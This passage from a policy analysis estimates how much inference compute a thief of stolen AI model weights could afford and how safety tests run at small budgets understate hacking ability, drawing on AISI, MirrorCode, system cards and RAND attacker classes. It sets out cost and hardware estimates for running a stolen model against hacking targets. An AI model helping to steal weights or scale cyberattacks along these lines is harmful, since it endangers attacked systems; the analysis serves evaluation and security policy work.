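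A larger budget also makes models appear to improve faster. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In its later analysis, AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one. A developer who tests every new model with the same small budget would then underestimate hacking ability by more with each new model.

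### An unclear exponent

How much a larger budget raises capability depends on an exponent that AISI reports ambiguously. AISI describes the relation between tokens and human time, meaning how long a task takes a person, as a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. Its chart puts tokens on the vertical axis and human time on the horizontal, which suggests that tokens grow as human time raised to that power. But in AISI's examples, tokens grow much faster than human time: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The opposite reading, in which human time grows as tokens raised to the power 0.7 to 1.0, comes closer to these examples.

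The time horizons provide another check. A budget 20 times as large lengthened them about six- or sevenfold, which corresponds to human time growing as tokens to the power 0.60 to 0.65. The possibilities compare as follows:

| Basis | Tokens for a one-hour task, relative to a one-minute task | Length of task within reach after a tenfold budget increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7–1.0 | 18 to 60 times | 10 to 27 times as long |
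| Human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7–1.0 | 60 to 350 times | 5 to 10 times as long |
| AISI's examples | About 1,000 times | 3 to 4 times as long |
| AISI's time horizons | 550 to 940 times | 4 to 4.5 times as long |

The examples and the horizons roughly agree, although the examples give only orders of magnitude and a time horizon doesn't measure the smallest budget that succeeds. On this evidence, a thief with ten times the budget could take on hacking tasks about four times as long. The most literal reading of the exponent gives tasks ten or more times as long, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's other numbers.

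### A billion tokens for one program

The largest budgets so far come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR. The model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include interpreters, compression tools and bioinformatics software. In the original tests, most attempts had a budget of 1 billion tokens. Epoch AI's public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

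Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rare command for changing dates. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days. Both attempts would have counted as failures in a test limited to a few million tokens, regardless of the model's ability.

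These conditions suit long runs unusually well. According to Epoch AI's account of the method, the model can run the original program repeatedly, compare the output with that of its own version, and score its code against a set of visible tests without ending the session. About a third of the tests stay hidden so that the model can't pass by memorising outputs. Models may have seen some of the original code in training, but they rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did.

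Even with budgets of this size, models left much of the benchmark unsolved. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 ranked first in June, solving 56% of tasks.

A billion-token run also doesn't prove that extra compute makes a model more capable. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, notes that inference costs can rise because models are completing larger tasks. A 16,000-line program takes more tokens to write than a 100-line one, which is different from using more compute to get a better result on a task of the same size. In either case, a thief needs a large budget for a large program, but so does an honest customer, and the price may still be a small fraction of what the human work would cost. MirrorCode does show that a tester with a small budget can completely miss an ability the model already has.

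### Plateaus in public benchmark results

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reaches a less alarming conclusion in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which examines whether governments could still limit dangerous AI by limiting training compute, or whether developers could get around such limits with more inference. Ruiloba Portilla collected published results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on four tests: graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), the AIME mathematics exam, Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla then sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

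In every half-year period, performance flattened or fell beyond a certain number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and, on most of the tests, could use more tokens before their scores peaked. But the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend over time.

Each point on these curves is a different model, or the same model at a different setting, whereas AISI's curves follow one model as its budget grows. A weak model that writes very long answers appears at the right-hand end and pulls the average down. Averaging the ten best results in each band adds to this, because in a crowded band all ten are excellent, while in a sparse band they may include nearly every result. The curve could therefore bend down even if every model improved with more tokens.

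The budgets are also far smaller. The token counts appear to be totals for a whole test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a total of 1.6 million tokens would be only about 8,000 per question. The smallest cap that McFadyen and colleagues used was 5 million tokens for one run at one question, about 600 times as much. Ruiloba Portilla also acknowledges leaving out repeated sampling. The analysis shows that single answers to exam questions soon stop improving as they get longer, which fits the studies of overthinking. It can't show what an agent with tools gains between 1 million and 100 million tokens.

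One part of the analysis follows two individual models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They came out on the same day, and the larger took about nine times as much training compute. Both usually scored higher with more reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it to catch up. Overall, the larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that on hard tasks, extra inference helps strong models most, and those are the models most worth stealing.

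### Task, feedback and method

Both bodies of work include results on Humanity's Last Exam, and those results nearly agree. Without feedback, most of the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off, and newer models did not gain faster than older ones. Going beyond the usual budget added 8 points without feedback and 15 with it. Extra compute stops helping fairly soon on questions that depend mostly on what the model knows.

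The curves that keep rising come mostly from tasks where the model can act and see the result, such as hacking or rebuilding a program. AISI expects the gains to be largest where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, and smaller where feedback is slow or noisy. Extra compute should therefore help less with laboratory biology.

Software repairs don't fit this explanation well. The model can run code there too, yet the curves were nearly flat beyond 16 million tokens. A likely reason is that a repair can pass every check the model runs and still fail the hidden tests that decide the score. The model then treats the repair as finished, because the feedback hasn't revealed the remaining mistake.

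Some plateaus come from measuring success as a percentage. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten near the top even if the model keeps getting more reliable. METR suggests measuring orders of magnitude of error in such cases. Going from 90% to 99% adds only 9 points but cuts failures tenfold, which is a great improvement for an attack with many steps. If an attack has 32 steps that must all work and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time.

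### How much training can inference replace?

The rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute gives a rough idea of how far a thief could push a stolen model beyond its normal level. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated this rate from five techniques, including repeated sampling, chains of thought and tree search, the method game-playing programs use to look ahead.

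Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* later adopted, is that each technique can cut one kind of compute by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) if the other increases by somewhat more than one. With repeated sampling, for example, the programming system AlphaCode could match its usual performance with a tenth of the training compute and about 30 times the inference compute. Combining techniques might cut training compute by two or three orders of magnitude, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected little benefit from combining more than two, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. In an essay for Forethought that draws partly on the same work, Ord concluded that multiplying inference compute by 10 often improves results as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 3 to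 10.

Ruiloba Portilla's data on newer models agree with the older estimates. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. These counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4.

On the long-document test, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score. This comparison covers only one score on one test, and the training compute for most closed models is an outsider's estimate. Token counts probably overstate the extra inference compute needed, since models trained with less compute are often smaller and use less computation per token.

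If such a rate held over a wider range, a thief with 100 times the normal inference budget could get results like those of a model trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute, but it probably does not hold everywhere. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* limits the trade between training and inference compute to a range that often spans a few orders of magnitude, beyond which returns diminish in both directions. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar limit using a mathematical model in which a judge picks the best of several answers. In that model, extra inference beats extra training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

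The limit is much higher for tasks where a computer can easily verify the answer and failed attempts do no harm. On these tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson thought that a user could make up for a thousandfold reduction in training compute with a millionfold increase in inference compute. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. Ruiloba Portilla takes the plateaus as evidence against the worry that inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁷. By Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate, a thief could close that gap on a suitable hacking task, but only with a million times the normal inference compute.

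## Why a developer's deployment settings understate the model

How much a thief could gain from extra inference depends on the starting point. Four levels of performance are easy to confuse:

- what an ordinary user gets at the default settings
- what the highest paid tier offers
- what the developer's safety tests measured
- what the model could do with an unlimited budget

The first three levels don't always come in ascending order. OpenAI has tested one model's hacking ability with up to 64 helper agents working for more than a day, but it tested the same model's knowledge of biology partly with multiple-choice questions. Developers base security on what they have tested, so tight limits on a product don't imply weak security if the company tested the model under generous ones.

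### What customers can buy

Most leading models let users choose a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks and how many tools it uses. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for customers who build on the model, describes five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. High is the default for customers who pay by the token, and Anthropic finds that it already provides most of the gain in capability. In Anthropic's own coding tests, xhigh raised scores slightly and used many more tokens. Anthropic recommends max for measuring the most the model can do, or for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for a model released in September 2026, lists the same five levels.

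Models don't always perform best at the highest effort setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 first reported that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at max effort, but Anthropic later corrected this to high. A thief who only turned up the effort setting would probably gain little on ordinary coding. Larger gains would have to come from longer runs and more agents.

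GPT-6 Astra can write at most 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, in one answer, but a customer can ask it to continue as often as the account allows. Usage limits restrict subscribers more than this cap does. According to *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic advertised savings of up to 45% when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The savings came from a lower price for rereading text that the model had already processed. Subscribers don't pay by the token, so they saved nothing, and some on the Max plan reported using up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes.

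Premium tiers offer more compute per question. Google offered Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan. Customers can also pay OpenAI to coordinate several agents. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry for the successor released in November, mentions a trial service that lets the model hand parts of a task to subagents.

Developers have good commercial reasons for these limits. A subscriber pays a fixed fee, so every extra token costs the developer money and brings in none. Chips are also scarce at busy times, and OpenAI's prices reflect this. Customers pay half the standard rate for work that can wait and three times the standard rate for the fastest service. Most customers want quick, cheap answers, and developers compete to provide them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer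 output tokens, so that customers can get more done within their usage limits. These reasons matter little to a thief who wants one valuable result and can wait for it.

### What the safety tests measured

Developers publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example of how much the information about test budgets can vary within one document. OpenAI rates its models against two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical, in three areas:

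| Area | What the text reveals about budgets | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | Up to 64 subagents and 12 to 29 hours for the first successes in the longest tests; a token cap of unstated size on one benchmark | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | No token budget | High |
| AI self-improvement | Limits on chips or time for some tests; no token budget | Below High |

In the longest hacking tests, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, both well defended. The experts supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at an effort setting called Ultra. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

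The security company Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's larger effort may explain some of the difference, but the targets were not the same, and only OpenAI gave Astra web access.

Astra had already reached the Critical threshold for hacking, so a larger budget couldn't have raised its rating there. A larger budget could have mattered in biology or AI self-improvement, where Astra was still below a threshold and OpenAI disclosed less about budgets. In one test, Astra had five hours and one chip to improve a small model, half the time the full version of the test allows. In another, a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI used a scaffold with extra inference compute to produce strong reference solutions, but the scores measure how the model compared with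 them without that help.

OpenAI acknowledges that all its results are a lower bound and that longer runs, more training or other scaffolds might reveal more capability. For several of the advanced biology tests, it also ran a version of the model trained not to refuse, which removed refusals as a source of underestimation. Those tests are closer to what a thief could do after removing the safeguards, but they don't show how much more the model could do with a larger inference budget.

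Other developers sometimes publish even less. Google initially gave only a quick summary of its dangerous-capability tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Outside testers can't easily fill such gaps. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some had only days to study a new model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

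### Brown's case for much larger budgets

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that test budgets are far below what a serious attacker could spend. Tests typically cost less than $100 per task, whereas a state could spend more than $10 million on one. He thinks testers often can't reach the point where a model's performance plateaus, so they can't find out how capable it would be at its best. He criticised single-number benchmarks for the same reason in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, and proposed performance curves instead.

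The $100 figure fits what is known about the British government's hacking tests. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of work by AISI and Irregular, gives an average cost of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens and a maximum of $60. Irregular's hardest challenges cost up to $100.

Some tests cost much more. Rebuilding one program in Epoch AI's MirrorCode cost $251, and OpenAI's attack on the browser probably cost thousands. If 64 subagents had each written 50 tokens per second nonstop for 29 hours, they would have produced about 330 million tokens. At OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, those would cost about $17,000. Time spent waiting for tools would lower that figure and the text agents have to read would raise it, but the estimate is still hundreds of times less than $10 million.

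Testers can't simply spend as much on each task as a state could, because they have to test many tasks, while a thief pays only for the task it wants done. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and the tester runs each five times to get a reliable average, the whole test costs $50,000 at $100 per run and $5 billion at $10 million per run.

Brown's comparison spans five tenfold increases in budget, but it doesn't measure how much capability the extra spending adds. On medical conversations, where models level off early, another $10 million would probably add almost nothing. On hacking tasks, AISI's curves were still rising, but extending them from $100 to $10 million would be guesswork, and a thief would also need a way to coordinate that much work.

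### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

In early 2026, critics and developers disagreed over whether a product that spends more compute on each question needs its own safety tests. Google had published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for an earlier version of Deep Think. In its Gemini 3 announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google said it was giving safety testers access to the new Deep Think before subscribers got it.

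Google then upgraded Deep Think and published much higher scores, but no safety results. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. After critics objected, Google argued that the improvement did not trigger the requirements of its safety framework. It said it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them soon.

Brown thought the critics had overlooked the real mistake, which was testing the underlying model with too little inference. If Deep Think was only the existing model with more inference, anyone could already get similar or better results by building a scaffold and paying for the compute. He suggested asking how well a model would do with a very good scaffold and $1,000 of inference. If developers tested every model that way, releasing Deep Think would change little except to give casual users easier access to a good scaffold.

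thezvi agreed that the underlying model needed such tests, but replied that designing the scaffold is a large part of the cost. If Google's scaffold was clearly better than what outsiders could build, selling it would give them new capability, and it would need its own tests. This objection applies less to a skilled thief, who could build a scaffold or buy help, than to an ordinary customer.

The dispute rested on a mistake, because the upgraded Deep Think ran on a better model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released soon afterwards. That model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, according to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, and a preview of Deep Think based on it had reached 45.1% at 100 times the cost. Replacing the model therefore added 46 points, and Deep Think added only 7.5 more.

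This weakens Brown's reading of the case, though his general argument doesn't depend on it. Most of the improvement came from new weights, so tests of the previous model could not have replaced tests of this one. Google later reported that, once it accounted for the extra cost, Deep Think looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

OpenAI had faced a similar choice in 2025 with GPT-5 Pro, which used the ordinary GPT-5 reasoning model with parallel inference. It treated most safety results for the ordinary model as good evidence about the Pro version and did not repeat those tests. But it tested the Pro version on biology, because the ordinary model was already near the High threshold and extra inference could improve performance.

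### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The best public example of inference on the scale Brown has in mind comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow by proving that a smooth fluid, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

OpenAI started the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It divided its agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of each problem, some requiring a proof and others a disproof. The agents could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished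 about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages each if the number of agents stayed near 10,000. At GPT-6 Astra's price, the tokens would cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. The amount per agent is only a few times what it cost to rebuild the MirrorCode program, so most of the scale came from the number of agents. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison (2026) priced OpenAI's whole effort, 300 billion output tokens on several problems, at $15 million.

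The run shows that a developer can usefully spend millions of dollars on inference for one task, but not how much of the success came from that budget. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it switched the agents to a further-trained version during the run. A fair comparison would test Astra on the same problem with the same budget, or the new model with a much smaller budget, but OpenAI reported neither. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget, so better weights probably account for part of the result.

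A result on an easier problem in the same effort suggests that the weights mattered a great deal. Nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. If each agent used tokens at the same rate, the Euler result would have cost less than $40,000 at Astra's price.

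OpenAI's staff also guided the work. When they saw the Euler solution, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to work from. They later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others, including the group that succeeded. A thief with the same weights and number of chips would still need people who could recognise a promising result and redirect the work.

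### How hidden is the gap?

The budgets in this section span six orders of magnitude:

| What the money buys | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- |
| One answer of maximum length from GPT-6 Astra | $6 |
| An average AISI hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens | $10 |
| Brown's typical safety test, per task | Under $100 |
| One program rebuilt in MirrorCode | $251 |
| OpenAI's first successful browser attack, rough estimate | Up to $17,000 |
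| The Navier–Stokes run, output tokens only | $6.5 million |
| What a state could spend on one task, according to Brown | Over $10 million |

A single score from one of the lower-budget tests doesn't show what the model would do with a larger budget. But anyone with enough money can find out part of the answer without stealing anything. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Rojas (2026) gives the newer Astra's price as $40 per million output tokens, so 130 billion tokens would cost $5.2 million. Skilled users can achieve a lot for less. Willison recounts how the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex extensively. They solved a version of the Euler problem before OpenAI began its effort, though their expertise makes it hard to say how much the models contributed.

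A customer would need more than money to repeat the Navier–Stokes run. Its agents produced about 410,000 tokens per second on average, and a developer would have to agree to supply that much capacity to one account. Customers also can't retrain GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TrustList, and OpenAI's safeguards would hinder a dangerous task. The developer faces none of these obstacles and could measure much more of the curve than it usually does, so the gap is often untested rather than hidden. The exception is an unreleased model like the one OpenAI used, which outsiders can't test at any price but a thief inside the company's systems might be able to copy.

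## How much inference a thief can afford

Those costs run from a few dollars to more than $10 million, and few thieves could cover the whole range. What a thief can afford also depends on hardware and time. If a thief has N machines that each process r tokens per second, and runs them for T seconds, the total inference budget is

N × r × T

The budget per task is this total divided by the number of tasks. A trillion tokens would cover 1,000 tasks at a billion tokens each, or 20,000 attempts at 50 million tokens each, the limit in AISI's hacking tests. An intelligence agency that wants to break into one system can use the whole total on that task. A company that steals a model to serve its own customers needs a much larger total, but must divide it among millions of requests and may use less inference on each than the original developer does.

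### What it takes to run a stolen model

The chips have to hold the whole model in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot with a trillion weights. At four bits per weight, it takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so the model fits but leaves little room for the data the chips store about each request. A rack of 72 newer GB200 chips has 13,400 gigabytes.

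A thief with barely enough hardware to run the model uses it inefficiently. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve hundreds of requests at once. By Epoch AI's formula, a GB200 rack reaches full output at about 870 simultaneous requests and produces less than 1% as much with a single request.

Serving only a few requests at a time is even less efficient for the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token (Aleph Alpha, *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, 2025). Different requests need different parameters, so a server handling many requests reads nearly the whole model and needs even more requests to spread that work thinly. A thief who makes hundreds of attempts in parallel gets this benefit automatically, unlike one who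 needs a single long run.

Generating tokens faster for each user also reduces the total number a chip can produce. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures how fast chips run popular models, describes one configuration in its *InferenceX Articles* where raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. In that configuration, a thief who can wait gets about 30 times as many tokens from the same chips as one who needs answers ten times as fast. Waiting matters little when the thief is searching for a flaw in a private copy of some software, but it could be a serious disadvantage during a live attack, when defenders are responding.

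Skilled engineers can matter as much as the number of chips. DeepSeek's V4 model initially ran badly on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days, using the same weights. Most of that gain probably came from fixing software that barely worked, but a thief could easily start with software in a similar state.

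Free software helps a thief run a stolen model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the open-source program SGLang, running on 12 rented servers, matched the performance of DeepSeek's own system. But the SGLang team was working with a published architecture, which someone who steals a closed model may not have.

Electricity becomes a serious constraint only for large operations. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The worldwide figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) work out to about 0.7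 kilowatts. At these rates, 80 chips draw about as much power as 40 to 70 American homes. A thief running 80,000 chips would need 50 to 90 megawatts and a data centre.

### The price of the theft and the price of using the model

RAND defines five classes of attacker, one for each of its five security levels, and gives each class a budget. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprints the definitions in full. The table's last column, added here, shows how many hacking runs with a 50-million-token limit each budget would buy at $10 per run, the average cost that AISI reported in March 2026.

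| Class | People | Time | Budget | Runs for the same sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | 100 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | 100,000 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | 1 million |
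| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | 100 million |

These budgets are the most that an attacker spends "on the specific operation" of stealing the weights, and they don't cover running the model afterwards. A disgruntled employee, who belongs to OC3, might copy a model worth billions of dollars without owning a single suitable chip. An intelligence agency might spend $10 million on the theft and then hand the weights to a national laboratory with a data centre. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations every year, so the budget for one operation is a poor guide to what the state could spend next. RAND also warns that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, which makes each further attack much cheaper than its full cost suggests.

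Thieves can also sell or publish the weights they steal. A criminal group with no use for the model might sell it to a government, whose budget would then determine how much inference it could run.

AISI's figure shows that almost anyone can afford some of the gain from extra inference. Its most expensive runs cost less than $60 each, so an attacker with $1,000 could afford at least 16 of them. In tests by AISI's partner Irregular, 1,000 turns cost less than $1 on easy challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones. In AISI's invented example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A criminal could reach the higher rate for about the price of a meal, even if the developer had tested only at the lower budget.

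### From servers to attempts

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures on running a large model. On one day in February 2025, its service used an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China. The service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion that day, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), which reproduces the company's statement. That comes to 3.4 billion tokens read and written per server per day.

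Other published rates look higher because they describe servers that each do only part of the work. DeepSeek uses some servers to process input and others to generate output. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives rates of 73,700 input tokens per second for each server in the first group and 14,800 output tokens per second for each server in the second. At those rates, about 95 servers processing input and 131 generating output would handle the whole day's traffic.

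At 50 million tokens per attempt, and at the rent of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the daily figures are:

| Servers | Chips | Rent per day | Tokens per day | Attempts per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80 | $3,840 | 34 billion | 680 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | $384,000 | 3.4 trillion | 68,000 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | $3.84 million | 34 trillion | 680,000 |

Each attempt costs $5.60 in chip rental. Newer tests under less favourable conditions give higher costs. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* lists $0.34 to $0.58 per million tokens, depending on where the user rents the chips, or $17 to $29 per attempt. Those prices are for a speed of 50 tokens per second per user, and slower service would cost less.

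The table probably overstates how much inference a thief can afford, because the most valuable models are likely to be larger than DeepSeek's. Their developers don't publish sizes, but prices are some indication. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, which uses about as many parameters per token as DeepSeek V3. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin and that Moonshot sells Kimi at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run as Kimi. On the same assumptions, GPT-6 Astra costs about six times as much.

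Agents also work with much longer texts than chatbots. DeepSeek's users sent fewer than four input tokens for every output token, while an agent may reread 128,000 tokens of its own records to write 1,000 more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens, but only 500 million with 128,000, a fortyfold drop. However, AISI's limit applies to input and output combined, and that total falls less than threefold, from 180 billion tokens per second to about 65 billion.

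If the model were six times as expensive to run and long texts cut output to a third, 10 servers could make about 40 attempts per day, 1,000 servers 4,000 and 10,000 servers 40,000. Rent would be nearly $100 per attempt, which is more than AISI paid for any of its runs. AISI tested older models, but it presumably paid prices that included the developers' margins, so the estimated cost is probably too high. This is most likely because the estimate ignores the savings from storing text that the model has already processed. More than half of DeepSeek's input tokens came from such a store.

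Even 40 attempts a day is a lot against one target. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the thief has a 55% chance of at least one success on the first day and a 98% chance by the end of the fifth.

### Hardware for ten thousand agents

To match the Navier–Stokes run, a thief would have to produce about 410,000 output tokens per second for 88 hours, by OpenAI's figures. How many chips that takes depends mostly on how much the agents read and how large the model is. Neither figure is public. For models of about the size of DeepSeek's or Kimi, published speeds give these estimates:

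| Source of the speed | Input per 1,000 output tokens | Chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's service, 2025 | 3,600 | 380 older chips (48 servers) |
| Epoch AI's estimate for current racks | 8,000 | 72 (1 rack) |
| Epoch AI's estimate for current racks | 25,000 | 240 to 290 (3 to 4 racks) |
| Epoch AI's estimate for current racks | 128,000 | 2,900 (40 racks) |

Nvidia's own figure falls within this range. *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* gives a maximum of over 30,000 tokens per second for eight Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200. At that speed, about 110 chips would be enough.

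OpenAI's unreleased model may well be larger than Kimi. If it takes six times as much compute to run and its agents read 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they wrote, the thief would need about 18,000 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives a retail price of $3 per chip-hour for another current chip. At that price, running 18,000 chips for 88 hours would cost almost $5 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that Axios reported. The most favourable case in the table, a single rack, would cost about $19,000.

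A thief with fewer chips could also run them for longer. With a tenth of the hardware, generating the same number of tokens would take 37 days instead of less than four. That delay would ruin the thief's chances in a race for scientific credit, but a government looking for a way into a rival's networks might not mind it.

### Who could get the chips

A criminal group would most likely rent servers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for commercial rent. With an OC3 operation's budget of $1 million, a group could rent ten servers for about 260 days. Buying ten servers would cost more than $1 million, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the price of one chip in the tens of thousands of dollars.

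A criminal group that rents chips must put the stolen weights on somebody else's machines and pay without revealing who it is. Ten servers among millions of chips would be hard to notice, though, and ChinaTalk argues that the American government needs something like a know-your-customer rule even to learn how China uses rented chips. The group can probably run hundreds of attempts at ordinary hacking tasks, but it is much less likely to get 18,000 chips, the engineers to run them and the experts to direct the work.

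A rival AI company already has chips and engineers, but they are busy, so running a stolen model would take chips away from other work. OpenAI, for example, split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference.

One day of DeepSeek's service illustrates how little a company might give up to run a stolen model. The service needed 278 servers at its peak, and on average 51 of those were spare. DeepSeek used the spare servers for research and training at night. If it had used them instead for attempts of 50 million tokens each, it could have made about 3,500 a day without slowing the service. A company could also replace its own model with the stolen one, and its chips would then do the same work with a better model.

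Most governments have far less computing power than the United States or China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. A country with a thousandth of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in early 2026 would have the equivalent of 15,000 H100s, enough for about 7,000 attempts per day even after the deductions for a larger model and longer texts. Private companies probably own most of those chips, so the government would have to rent or seize them.

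Money may not be the main obstacle for a poorer state either. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, and renting 1,000 servers for a year would cost $140 million. But cloud companies screen customers against sanctions lists, so North Korea would need front companies or smuggled chips.

### China's chips and export controls

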